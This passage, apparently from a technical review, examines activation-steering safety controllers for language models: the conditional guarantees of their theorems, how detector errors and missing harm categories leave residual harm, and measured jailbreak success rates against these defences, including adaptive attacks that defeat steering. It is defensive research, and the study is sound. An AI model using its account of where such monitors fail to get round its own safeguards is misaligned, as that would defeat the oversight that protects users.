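So the theorem describes the algorithm only loosely, and the good results are evidence for the algorithm more than for the theorem. Tran and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that BarrierSteer doesn't provide a worst-case safety guarantee, and that a corrected activation may still lie outside the region after one step. They give two reasons for the lack of a worst-case guarantee. Finite data can't certify a boundary for every possible trajectory, and the later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text from an activation that the barrier classifies as safe. Their guarantee therefore holds only if the learned barriers accurately capture the intended safety property.

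### A strict clearance in an idealised transformer

An activation can satisfy a barrier condition and still be arbitrarily close to the boundary of the safe region. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that a controller can keep the activation a fixed distance from that boundary. Unlike BarrierSteer's theorem, their result covers a whole trajectory, but the proof replaces the language model with an idealised one.

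In the idealised transformer, depth is continuous time, and each token's vector moves smoothly over the surface of an ellipsoid instead of jumping from layer to layer. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, and the *clearance* c is the toxicity threshold minus that score. Because the controller acts only on the first token, it can't change the last token's score immediately. It can change how fast the score is changing, much as brakes change a robot's speed immediately but its position only over time, so it has to act early.

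To keep the clearance above a margin ε, Singh and colleagues use a penalty that becomes infinite at the margin:

V(c) = ln(c/(c − ε))

They choose a target clearance c* larger than ε and a rate β, and the controller enforces

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(c) − V(c*))

Whenever the penalty is higher than its value at the target, it has to fall. It can therefore never exceed the larger of its starting value and V(c*). Both are finite, so the clearance never reaches ε. Their Theorem 1 concludes that

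c(t) ≥ min(c(0), c*) > ε

The simulation uses a threshold of 0.5, with ε = 0.1, c* = 0.3 and β = 2. With these values, a trajectory that starts with a clearance of 0.2 should keep at least that much, so its toxicity score should never exceed 0.3.

The theorem covers such a start only if the clearance is already growing fast enough. At 0.2, the required rate is about 0.115 per unit of time. A prompt that starts there and whose clearance is shrinking falls outside the guarantee, although an operator would especially want a guarantee for such a prompt. Singh and colleagues note that a program can check the condition before generation starts, but they don't propose what to do with a prompt that fails.

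The other assumptions are demanding too. The toxicity score must be twice differentiable, which rules out many ordinary neural classifiers unless a smooth substitute replaces them. The first token must be able to push the last token in any direction along the surface. The controller must act continuously and with unlimited force. The score's gradient must not vanish, but it does vanish at the highest and lowest points that every smooth score has on a closed surface like an ellipsoid. The proof therefore has to exclude the neighbourhoods of such points, including the least toxic one, and the guarantee no longer holds if the trajectory enters them.

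Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens moving on a circle. In 150 runs without disturbances, no trajectory crossed the toxicity threshold, and the median closest approach to it was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an earlier barrier method. The improvement took about 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of the runs, the trajectory breached the margin that the theorem protects. The theorem assumes a controller that acts at every instant, but the simulated one acts at intervals, so the breaches don't contradict it. Singh and colleagues consider this difference a plausible cause of the breaches but haven't confirmed it with shorter intervals. If it is the cause, it will probably matter more in a network with a few dozen separate layers.

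The theorems apply to a simplified model of an LLM that leaves out separate layers, finite numerical precision, the masking that stops tokens from attending to later ones, and the random choice of tokens. The paper describes its guarantees as statements about this model and the toxicity score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

### Tracking a target and predicting an entry

Two related methods prove or compute something other than staying in a region. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, steer the activation towards a chosen target. At each layer k they take a steering direction v_k of length one and a target value for v_k·x_k. They then approximate every layer by a linear map, which lets them use a standard controller from the 1960s, the linear quadratic regulator, to plan corrections that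 take the later layers into account. Their method, Activation-LQR, comes with a bound on the tracking error:

|v_k·x_k − target_k| ≤ D + Σ over earlier layers i of g_(k,i) × (e_i + ½L_i‖δ_i‖²)

D is what remains of the initial error, and δ_i is the distance between the activation at layer i and a reference path made of average activations. e_i is how far the reference path departs from what the network would compute, and L_i is how quickly the layer departs from its linear approximation. g_(k,i) is the factor by which an error at layer i grows or shrinks by the time it reaches layer k. If the controller makes errors shrink fast enough, the bound stays small.

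A small tracking error means that the activation has roughly the intended component along v_k. It doesn't show that this amount corresponds to safe text, just as meeting the probe's threshold in LiSeCo doesn't. The constants L_i are also estimates. Skifstad and colleagues take the largest value they observe in sampled runs, and a run outside the sample could exceed it. The bound held in the ten runs they plot for Gemma-2-2B. On the same model, the method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.2%, a good result that the bound doesn't predict.

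Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, ask a question closer to the robot's braking distance, namely which activations are still harmless but already on course for harm. Control engineers call the set of such states, together with the failure states themselves, a *backward reachable tube*. Let ℓ(x_τ) be 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the text up to token τ is offensive. The value of the current state is the lowest ℓ that the rest of the response will reach:

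V(x_t) = minimum of ℓ(x_τ) over τ from t to the end

With this definition, V(x_t) ≤ 0 exactly when the classifier will label the text offensive now or later, provided the model always picks its most likely token. Computing V requires generating the rest of the response, so Karnik and Bansal train a neural network to estimate it from the current activation. This equivalence is not guaranteed to hold for the estimate. On Llama-2-7B, the better balanced of their two versions correctly classified 96% of the unsafe responses and 84% of the safe ones.

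Karnik and Bansal steer by sampling small changes to the activation and keeping the one with the highest estimated value, but they don't prove that this change leads out of the tube. Their more cautious version made 54% to 85% of otherwise unsafe responses safe, depending on the model. As a target, V is still closer to the intended safe region than a score for the text so far, because V concerns what the model will write. They note that their classifier covers only offensive language, and that misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks would need other classifiers.

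### Is a conditional guarantee better than none?

Cheng and Amo Alonso argue that it is, based on a distinction between *steering* and *control*. Steering pushes activations in a helpful direction without checking the result, so a push of fixed size may be too weak for one text and unnecessary for another. Control enforces a specified range for the score and leaves activations already in range unchanged. The operator therefore knows what the intervention has achieved inside the network.

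The guarantee also helps to locate failures. If the output is toxic even though every controlled layer met its limit, the fault must lie in the link between the probe's score and the text, not in the controller. Cheng and Amo Alonso propose using this to test whether a concept that a probe can read from the activations also drives what the model writes. In their results, the theorem held equally for language and toxicity, but the controller could switch the output almost completely from English to Spanish and could move toxicity only over a narrower range. With fixed-size steering, it would be hard to rule out that the push had been too weak for toxicity.

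Tran and colleagues provide some evidence that calculating the correction for each activation helps in practice. On Gemma-2-9B, 19.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and BarrierSteer reduced that to zero. When they still used the learned barrier to determine when to intervene but replaced the calculated correction with a fixed one, more attacks succeeded. Adding a fixed vector reduced the success rate only to 18.2%, and removing a fixed direction reduced it to 12.5%. The experiment can't show that the theorem's conditions hold.

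There is less evidence that a guarantee by itself reduces harm. LiSeCo was competitive with AcT, a steering method without a guarantee, at reducing toxic and negative text while keeping the text natural. Activation-LQR greatly reduced toxicity without enforcing a region. The conditional guarantee is therefore useful mostly because it removes one source of failure and makes the others easier to find. However, Tran and colleagues warn that safety steering can create a false sense of security, and using the word "guarantee" without stating its condition adds to this risk.

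## How does the detector's error enter the guarantee?

A theorem about a learned region limits how often the model's activations lie outside it. The model can also produce harm from activations inside the region, wherever the detector classifies a harmful state as harmless. The theorem bounds only the harm from outside the region, so a controller can bring every activation inside and still leave the model as harmful as before.

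### Harm from outside the region and harm from inside it

To keep the accounting simple, suppose that each output depends on a single activation, which the detector scores once. Let H be the event that the output is harmful. The activation that the model continues from, after any correction, is either inside the learned region or outside it, so

P(H) = P(H and outside) + P(H and inside)

The first term is at most P(outside). If a theorem proves that P(outside) ≤ δ, it follows that

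P(H) ≤ δ + P(H and inside)

The last term is the *residual harm*, the share of outputs that are harmful even though the activation satisfies the guarantee. A theorem about the controller doesn't bound it. If the learned region were inside the intended one, the residual harm would be at most ε, the accepted risk, and the total would be at most δ + ε. Otherwise, the residual harm can be anything up to 1.

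LiSeCo's formula places every activation within the limits, so δ = 0. But then every output comes from inside the region, "H and inside" is the same event as H, and the bound reads

P(H) ≤ P(H)

which is true of any language model, with or without a controller.

The controller moves the activations it corrects into the region, and if the model still writes something harmful from there, that harm counts toward the second term. Measuring the second term on the uncontrolled model misses this harm. Even if most of that model's harmful outputs come from outside the region, a controller that moves every activation inside may leave more harmful outputs than the few that originally came from inside.

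### Blocking or steering the flagged outputs

Take an invented model that produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, which gives four groups:

- harmful and flagged: 180
- harmful and missed: 20
- harmless and flagged: 490
- harmless and passed: 9,310

The detector flags 670 outputs, or 6.7% of the total, and misses 20, or 0.2%.

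If the operator replaces every flagged output with a fixed, harmless refusal, only the 20 missed outputs do harm. The residual harm is then 0.2%, which is the detector's own error. A test on held-out examples estimates this error directly, as long as those examples resemble the ones in use. However, 490 users, almost three quarters of those who get a refusal, would otherwise have received a harmless answer.

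Steering is an attempt to avoid this cost. The controller corrects the 670 flagged activations and lets the model answer. Let r be the share of these *moved states* from which the model still writes something harmful. The residual harm is then

0.2% + 6.7% × r

If r = 0, steering is as safe as blocking, and the 490 users get their answers. If r = 0.1, the residual harm is 0.87%, more than four times as high as with blocking. If r is about 0.27, the residual harm is 2%, and the controller has not reduced harm at all. The same theorem holds in all three cases, because the controller has brought all 670 activations within the limits.

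The detector's accuracy is also the same in all three cases, because its calculation doesn't involve r. The detector classifies 180 + 9,310 outputs correctly, or 94.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 98%, since only 2% of the outputs are harmful. Held-out examples are activations that the model produced by itself, together with the text that followed, while r concerns activations that the controller produced, which may be unlike any natural ones.

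After the correction, the detector can't measure r, the fraction of moved activations that still lead to harmful outputs. With r = 0.1, the steered model writes 87 harmful outputs, and the detector scores the activation behind each one as acceptable. It caught 90% of harmful outputs before steering but catches none afterward, so running it again would change nothing. The scores from before the correction are still useful, because one in ten of the moved activations leads to harm, compared with about one in 470 of the others. An operator who records which activations the controller moved can therefore check those outputs first. To measure r, someone has to judge what the model writes from the moved activations.

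### When steering does more harm than good

The break-even value of 0.27 is 180/670, the share of flagged outputs that were harmful before steering. Steering reduces harm only if r is below this share.

The moved states come from two groups, and it helps to treat them separately. Let a be the share of the 180 harmful ones that stay harmful, and b the share of the 490 harmless ones that the correction makes harmful. The number of harmful outputs is then

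20 + 180a + 490b

If b = 0, steering can fail to help but can't make matters worse. However, b may not be zero, because the correction moves the activation towards the detector's safe side, which isn't necessarily the real one. For example, when a model is refusing a harmful request, its activations may reflect the subject of the request. If the detector flags them, the correction could disturb the refusal.

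This matters more when harm is rarer. In the example, if steering repaired all 180 harmful outputs, it would have to spoil 37% of the wrongly flagged ones to cancel the benefit. If only 10 in 10,000 outputs were harmful and the detector had the same error rates, it would catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 500 harmless outputs. Spoiling 1.8% of those 500 would cancel the benefit of repairing all 9. An experiment with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence of whether steering reduces harm in ordinary use, where most of the activations it moves were already harmless.

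### LiSeCo's probe scores and its text

Cheng and Amo Alonso measured both the probes' scores and the generated text, although their theorem covers only the scores. For toxicity, they used the first ten words of online comments as prompts, keeping between 160 and 186 for each of three models. The prompts were harmless, but without control the model continued half of them with toxic text. They then forced the probes' scores into narrow ranges, from 0–0.02 to 0.98–1, and counted the toxic continuations.

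The share of toxic continuations rose steadily with the target but did not match it. Some continuations were still toxic when every controlled activation scored near 0, and some were still harmless when every one scored near 1. The share with negative sentiment covered more of the range than the toxic share, but it did not reach either end.

Since LiSeCo makes δ zero, all the remaining toxicity is residual harm. The counts don't separate toxic outputs that the probes missed from those that the correction failed to repair. Failed repairs probably account for most of these outputs at the strictest settings, because a toxic state would need a natural score below 0.02 to escape correction. Differing definitions of toxicity can't explain the remaining toxicity, because the same classifier labelled the training texts and judged the output.

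The language experiment shows the difference between accuracy and control more clearly. Its probes distinguish English from Spanish almost perfectly, and treating English as the "harm" gives a rough idea of r. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a separate classifier rated the continuations as Spanish with an average probability of about 99%. On Gemma-2-2B the average was 91%, so the amount of unwanted English differed severalfold between models whose probes were about equally good.

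Gemma often needed several tokens to switch from English to Spanish. One prompt began a sentence about a flight, and the model continued in English about flying from San Francisco to Honolulu before writing "You can also take a vuelo de avión". The controller had also corrected the activations for the English words, so by the theorem their scores were within the limits. Cheng and Amo Alonso observe that the method works less well once the prompt already has the unwanted property, and recommend using it to prevent that property rather than remove it.

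They also varied which layers they controlled. The theorem holds at every controlled layer, whichever layers those are, but the average probability that the text was Spanish ranged widely across the three models:

- last layer only: 0.40 to 0.45
- middle layer only: 0.46 to 0.78
- all layers from the eighth onwards: 0.92 to 0.99

Half of the prompts in the main test set were already in Spanish, so a figure near 0.45 may mean that the control had almost no effect. The failure at the last layer more likely occurs because the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the probe than because the probes are poor, since probe accuracy levels off around the middle of the network. People who attack image classifiers look for such small changes because they can flip the classifier's output while leaving the rest of the input nearly the same. Repeating the correction at about twenty layers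 gives the later layers more chances to turn it into different words.

Cheng and Amo Alonso similarly conclude that a linear change can't always control a concept that a linear probe can read from the activations. They also rule out label type as an explanation, because language and toxicity both had labels at or near 0 and 1 but were the best and worst of the three tasks.

### The more accurate detector defended less well

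Chen and colleagues compared the Safety Polytope with an ordinary neural classifier on three models, and found the less accurate detector safer on one of them, Ministral-8B. The two detectors had the same number of parameters. They used the same procedure to steer with both detectors, and also used the polytope for a form of blocking. The table gives test accuracy and the average success rate of nine attacks, in per cent.

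| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the polytope | 91.2 | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 97.3 | 92.9 | 87.6 |
| Attack success, no defence | 12.9 | 55.8 | 27.6 |
| Attack success, steering with the classifier | 5.1 | 40.5 | 16.4 |
| Attack success, steering with the polytope | 0.3 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| Attack success, blocking with the polytope | 0.02 | 0.2 | 11.5 |

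The classifier was more accurate than the polytope on every model, but steering with it stopped fewer attacks. On Llama2-7B, most of the classifier's apparent benefit came from one attack that adapts to the defence. Steering with the classifier reduced that attack's success rate from 60% to zero, and steering with the polytope reduced it to 2%. Across the other eight attacks, the classifier reduced the average success rate only from 7.0% to 5.7%, while the polytope reduced it to 0.05%.

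Unfamiliar attacks can't explain this, because Chen and colleagues trained both detectors on the three attacks that worked best against each model, leaving aside the adaptive one. For Llama2-7B, judging by the success rates, these were GCG, AutoPrompt and UAT, which are automated methods that search for a string of tokens to break the model's safety training. Together they succeeded 17.7% of the time without a defence and 14.9% of the time when the classifier steered. So 84% of the successful attacks still worked against a detector that was 97% accurate on held-out data from the same three methods.

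Missed detections probably can't explain it either. Suppose about 17.7% of the test activations were unsafe, in line with the success rate. Even if all the classifier's errors were unsafe activations it took for safe ones, it missed only 2.7 of those 17.7 percentage points, or 15% of the unsafe activations. Most of the surviving attacks must then have involved activations that the classifier flagged but the steering failed to repair.

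This failure could come from either term of the bound. The steering procedure takes 100 gradient steps on a penalty for leaving the region, which doesn't ensure that the activation ends up inside. If the classifier's score is nearly flat around a harmful state, the gradient is small and the state may stay outside. Alternatively, the state may enter the region and still be harmful. The attack rates don't distinguish these cases, so the comparison doesn't measure r, though it does show that accuracy is a poor guide to defence.

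The same ambiguity affects the experiment in which Tran and colleagues replaced BarrierSteer's calculated correction with fixed ones. States that the detector missed are unlikely to have caused the extra successful attacks, because no attacks succeeded when the same detector was used with the calculated correction. But a fixed correction may also leave the activation outside the safe region.

On Ministral-8B, steering with the more accurate detector sometimes increased harm. It raised AutoPrompt's success rate from 48% on the undefended model to 74%, and UAT's from 41% to 50%. Steering can therefore turn harmless outputs into harmful ones, so b is not always zero.

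### What blocking costs, and when steering beats it

Comparing steering and blocking with the same polytope comes closest to isolating the effect of the moved states. On Ministral-8B, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against blocking and 3.0% against steering. Most of the difference comes from the adaptive attack, which succeeded 14% of the time against steering and never against blocking.

But blocking cut the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing on its four-option questions. With steering, the score was 63.3%. For an ordinary assistant, it may well be reasonable to accept an attack success rate 2.8 percentage points higher to keep a model that can still answer questions. Steering had a much smaller advantage on Llama2-7B, where blocking lowered the MMLU score by only about one point.

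Some of steering's success may also come from producing incoherent text instead of a coherent, safe answer. Chen and colleagues report that steering can produce incoherent output under attack, especially on Ministral-8B. A judge that looks for harmful content counts this output as a successful defence. That is acceptable when the request was malicious, but when the detector has wrongly flagged a harmless request, gibberish helps the user no more than a refusal would.

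The results for Qwen2-1.5B seem to contradict the worked example, where steering can at best equal blocking. Excluding the adaptive attack, which defeated both defences at least 90% of the time, 0.8% of attacks succeeded against steering and 1.7% against blocking. The example assumes one activation per output, but a real response has hundreds. Blocking, which Chen and colleagues call rejection, replaces a flagged token with "Sorry" and lets the model continue, so the model can still write something harmful from activations that the detector misses. Steering at an early token changes all the later activations and may move the response away from regions where the detector misses harm. Over a whole response, steering can therefore prevent some of the harm that the detector would have missed, an effect that the formula with a single r leaves out.

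### What the proof is worth

A proof still removes the controller as a source of error, and it does so for every input. The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much removing that error reduces harm. Suppose a controller without a proof leaves 2% of the 670 flagged activations outside the region. That is about 13 activations, or 0.13% of all outputs. Even if all of them led to harm, a proof that ruled them out would reduce harm by less than a fifth of the 0.67 percentage points that moved states contribute when r = 0.1.

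An operator could also find those 13 activations without a theorem. The operator already runs the detector, so they can score each activation again after the correction and count the ones outside the limits. For a linear probe, this takes one extra dot product per layer. In robotics, a proof of invariance covers states that nobody can check, because they fall between measurements or the robot hasn't reached them yet. LiSeCo's theorem covers the detector's score, which is available at every step, so the proof mainly saves the computation needed to check it. Proofs about whole trajectories, such as the one by Singh and colleagues for an idealised transformer, would save more, because they rule out violations before the model generates any text.

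A stronger advantage is that the guarantee covers every input. LiSeCo's δ stays zero whatever anyone types, so an attacker has to find harmful activations that the probe scores as safe, or activations that stay harmful after the correction. How much harder this makes the attack depends on the detector.

Unlike δ, residual harm depends on who uses the model, because it is an average over those users. In the worked example, the detector misses one harmful output in ten. A user who finds a type of request whose harmful outputs it misses can keep sending such requests, and the detector may then miss nearly all of that user's harmful outputs. The bound adds δ, which holds for everyone, to a residual harm measured on a particular set of prompts, so the sum holds only for similar prompts.

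Attacks that adapt to the defence show how large the difference can be. On Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer reduced the success rate of nine standard attacks to zero at every steering strength from 0.01 to 1. At the same strengths, an adaptive attack succeeded 53% to 73% of the time, compared with 70% against the undefended model. On Llama-2-7B, BarrierSteer cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 72% to 1.6%. The same theorem applies to both models and both kinds of attack. BarrierSteer doesn't guarantee that a corrected activation lands inside the region, so some of the successful attacks on Gemma may have involved activations that remained outside it. LiSeCo's stronger guarantee would rule those out.

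## Which harms do the chosen concepts leave out?

Every detector misses some examples of the kinds of harm it was trained on, and a test on held-out data shows how often. A detector may also miss whole kinds of harm that nobody put in the data. The test set usually comes from the same list of harms as the training set, so a detector can score 99% and still miss a harm that isn't on the list.

### A missing constraint makes the region too large

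Suppose that a state is safe only if it satisfies n conditions, one for each kind of harm:

c_k(x) ≤ 0 for every k from 1 to n

Researchers have learned only m of these conditions, each perfectly. Adding a condition can only remove states from a region, so the learned region contains the whole intended region plus the states that satisfy the m learned conditions but break at least one of the others.

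No theorem about the learned conditions can reveal the excess, because it doesn't include the missing conditions. In the two-dimensional picture, the point (2, 0.5), which represents calm instructions for poisoning someone, was in the excess until somebody thought to add the inequality x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.

### Two lists of fourteen harms

A harm can be among the chosen concepts and still have a weak constraint. Chen and colleagues tested the Safety Polytope on each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. On Qwen2-1.5B, with the best number of facets for each category, accuracy was 93.5% for animal abuse and 93.1% for privacy violations but only 71.5% for misinformation. With a single facet, accuracy on misinformation was 50%, probably no better than guessing.

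Misinformation may be hard to detect because a statement's truth depends on facts that a small model hasn't learned, whereas a text about animal abuse has a recognisable subject. This explanation fits the later results of Uehara and colleagues, whose classifiers reached about 95% on misinformation with the newer and larger Qwen3.5-9B, compared with about 70% with Qwen2-1.5B. Uehara and colleagues leave detecting harms outside BeaverTails to future work.

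Better models may strengthen a weak category, but they can't add a missing one. WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful prompts, also has 14 risk categories, but they differ from those in BeaverTails. It has separate categories for cyberattacks and copyright, which BeaverTails lacks, while BeaverTails has one for animal abuse. When Tran and colleagues collected responses from Qwen2-1.5B to the WildGuardMix prompts, 51% of the tokens in the cyberattack category came from unsafe responses, compared with 29% in the next highest category, disinformation campaigns. BeaverTails may contain some cyberattacks under broader headings such as unethical behaviour, but a reasonable-looking list can evidently lack a heading for the harm a model is most prone to.

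### Can a barrier for one harm catch the others?

An incomplete list of harms would matter less if a detector trained on some harms also caught others. The best evidence that this happens comes from an experiment by Tran and colleagues, who trained a separate barrier for each WildGuardMix category and then controlled Qwen2-1.5B with one barrier or with all of them. They used 320 prompts per category for training and 80 for testing, for a total of 1,120 test prompts.

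| Barriers in use | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.77 |
| One (average over the 14) | 4.74 |
| One: defamation, the lowest | 2.95 |
| One: toxic language, the highest | 6.61 |
| All 14, merged by the smooth minimum | 0.86 |
| All 14, correcting only the two worst violations | 10.60 |

A single barrier cut the number of harmful responses from 255 to about 53, and the merged barriers cut it to about 10. Only one test prompt in 14 belongs to the category a given barrier was trained on, so most of the single-barrier reduction must come from other categories. Even the copyright barrier reduced the harmful rate to 5.7%. Copyright has little in common with violence or hate speech, so the barrier probably detects something more general, such as the model complying with a request it would normally refuse. This coverage could extend to unlisted harms that the model represents as objectionable,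 but perhaps not to others.

This result could also arise because the controller disrupts most answers, which would reduce every kind of harm, listed or not. Tran and colleagues ran this experiment at steering strength 1 and report only the harmful rate. In their HarmBench experiments, the same model at the same strength refused 77% of harmless prompts. Results on harmless prompts would help to distinguish this disruption from real transfer.

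The last row of the table supports the suspicion that the form of the correction matters a great deal. The region where activations satisfy all 14 barriers lies inside the region for each single barrier, so it excludes at least as much harm. Yet when the controller corrected only the two worst violations, the harmful rate was more than twice the average for a single barrier.

The experiment also doesn't test harms outside the list. Every test prompt comes from the same 14 categories, one of which is "Others". The runs with a single barrier come closest to such a test, since 13 categories are new to each barrier, but all 14 belong to one dataset. The same classifier labels and judges, so any harm it doesn't detect counts as safe. A better test would train on WildGuardMix and use prompts written under a different policy, with a judge that applies that policy and a set of harmless prompts for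 comparison.

### Excluding known harm or admitting known safety

A safe region can be defined to exclude only states that resemble known harm, or to admit only states that resemble known safe behaviour. The two approaches differ most on unfamiliar states, which the first admits and the second excludes.

In the two-dimensional picture, a state at (−20, 3) is far from every training text. Its probe score is −20 + 2 × 3 = −14, well below the limit of 4, so the probe assigns it a near-zero probability of being toxic. It also satisfies the second inequality, since −20 − 3 = −23. The state is therefore inside the safe region, although nobody knows what the model would write from it.

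Now suppose that three texts known to be harmless lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), and that the region is the triangle with those corners. The triangle excludes the unfamiliar state and the poisoning instructions at (2, 0.5), without anyone having to list them. But it also excludes the harmless state at (1.8, 1), because no known harmless text lies beyond it on that side.

The triangle is a small case of a *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of some given points. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that such a region is safe under certain assumptions. Their setting is an agent, such as a self-driving car, whose behaviour has a vector f of average features. Each unknown safety rule has the form φ·f ≤ ξ. If the demonstrations f₁ to f_k all obey a rule, then so does any mixture of them, because

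φ·(λ₁f₁ + … + λ_k f_k) = λ₁(φ·f₁) + … + λ_k(φ·f_k) ≤ ξ

where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. Drivers who turn left and drivers who turn right may want different things, but they obey the same rules of the road, and the mixtures of their behaviour obey those rules too.

The proof holds for every linear rule that the demonstrations satisfy, including rules nobody has thought of. For rules of this form, it therefore solves the problem of missing constraints without a list of harms. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is the largest region with this guarantee, because any behaviour outside it violates some set of rules that the demonstrations satisfy. Guaranteeing a larger region would require further evidence or assumptions.

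The Safety Polytope started from this result, but computing the hull took too much computation, so Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that also used labelled unsafe examples. The resulting region excludes known harms instead of admitting only what is known to be safe. It is no longer conservative, because its facets move in response to harmful examples, and a kind of harm with no examples may have no facet to exclude it.

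Faster computation alone wouldn't restore it. A program can test whether a state is in the hull without listing the facets, by searching for suitable weights λ. This is a standard linear programming problem, though solving one for every token would be slow. A bigger obstacle is that a hull around harmless texts would probably exclude most harmless states, so the controller would alter most ordinary activations. Even the box that Kezins and colleagues drew around toxic texts left out most new toxic texts for one model, and the hull of a set of points always lies inside the smallest box around them.

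The theorem also concerns an agent's average behaviour over time, while the Safety Polytope checks one activation at a time. The theorem assumes that harm is linear in the features, which fails for harms that arise from a combination of features.

### When the parts are harmless

In a space with one coordinate for how much a text concerns taxes and another for how threatening it is, a long explanation of tax law might lie at (3, 0) and the villain's speech in a thriller at (0, 3). Both are harmless. A message that impersonates the tax authority and threatens the reader with arrest might lie at (1.5, 1.5), halfway between them.

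Every convex region that contains the two harmless texts also contains the scam. A polytope over these coordinates must therefore include the scam or exclude one of the harmless texts. The convex hull of the harmless texts would wrongly certify the scam as safe. A curved boundary can exclude the scam alone, but a researcher has to include such scams in the training data to place the boundary correctly.

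Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, respond to this problem with rules over several concepts. They train a detector for 23 "cognitive elements", such as building trust, making a threat, discussing taxation or telling the user to click on something. An operator then writes rules in Boolean logic:

- tax scam: threaten AND taxation
- phishing: create content AND (click OR provide something OR personal information)

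A rule usually applies to the whole conversation, so its elements may occur at different points. In 46% of the malicious dialogues that GAVEL detected, no token had more than one active element, so a rule that checked one token at a time would have missed the combination.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse, each paired with harmless conversations on closely related subjects. GAVEL's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless conversations, was 96%, and it raised almost no false alarms. A classifier trained directly on each kind of misuse reached 92%, but for phishing it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. GAVEL's advantage may be smaller in ordinary use, because GPT-4.1 generated both the training examples and the nine test sets. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, an outside dataset.

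Rules make it easier to add a harm that somebody has noticed. Rozenfeld and colleagues provide a tool that turns a description of a violation into elements, rules and training examples. In one test, a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice, and GAVEL caught 73% of the cases by looking for trust-building together with healthcare. Healthcare wasn't among the original 23 elements, so this rule required a new one. Twenty-three elements form 253 pairs and 1,771 triples, and someone has to decide which of them are dangerous. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't attempt an exhaustive set of rules. They hope a community will build one over time, as security researchers do for computer attacks. They also tested GAVEL only as a detector, so it comes with no guarantee about corrected activations.

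### Measuring what is missing

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a way around hand-made lists of harms because they learn their features without labels. If the list of features contained everything in the activation, an operator could go through it and mark the dangerous entries. The usual measure of how much the list captures is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

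An autoencoder can reproduce almost all of the variance even when its list of concepts is far from complete. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few enormous activation values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Suppose this direction holds 99.88% of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly. If the autoencoder then misses a third of everything else, it loses only 0.04 percentage points and still scores 99.96%. They report a case with almost exactly these numbers. Training the autoencoder with the dominant direction removed reduced the error in the rest by up to 34%, so part of the problem is fixable.

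Researchers can measure completeness directly on artificial activations because they choose the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with 3,200 features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. All four recovered almost only the most frequent features. This is discouraging for safety because a severe harm, such as help with a nerve agent, may be rare in the training text.

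Even when the true features are known, some measures don't show how many of them an autoencoder missed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data, includes a score that pairs learned features with true ones and averages the pairs' similarity over whichever set is smaller. An autoencoder with 100 features that perfectly matched 100 of 3,200 true ones would therefore get the top score while missing 97% of the true features. An operator who cares about completeness needs to know the share of true features that the autoencoder found.

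The true features of a real model are unknown, but the autoencoder's reconstruction error can suggest whether it has missed any. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) checks how well a linear function of the activation can predict this error. Pure noise would be unpredictable, so a predictable error suggests that the autoencoder has missed features with a regular structure, though the test does not identify them.

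A feature on the list can also fail to respond when an operator would expect it to. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in an optimal list, no feature is active only when another one is. Text about nerve agents is always text about chemistry, so an optimal list can't have a general chemistry feature and a nerve-agent feature that is active only alongside it. Instead, the chemistry feature might be inactive on text about nerve agents, and a more specialised feature active in its place. An operator who watched only the chemistry feature would then miss the text about nerve agents.

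A simpler approach is to use the harms that testers find to estimate how much harm a list misses. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for a similar problem, estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught. If testers sorted 500 harmful outputs by kind and 15 kinds appeared only once, about 3% of further harmful outputs would be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate assumes that later users ask for the same things as the testers did and that the testers can recognise a new kind of harm.

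## Do the learned directions measure the intended concept and nothing else?

A detector trained on thousands of labelled examples of a harm can still detect something else. Training can produce any direction that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and the two sets usually differ in wording, format and subject as well as in harm. Even a direction that tracks the harm may also respond to other concepts, because a model represents a very large number of concepts with only a few thousand coordinates.

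### How a probe can succeed on wording alone

Suppose a researcher takes harmful prompts from a collection of questions beginning "How do I" and harmless ones from a collection of commands such as "Write a poem about autumn". A probe that only distinguishes questions from commands will classify almost all of them correctly, including those held out for testing, because the held-out prompts differ in the same way. A safe region defined by this probe would admit a harmful command and exclude a harmless question.

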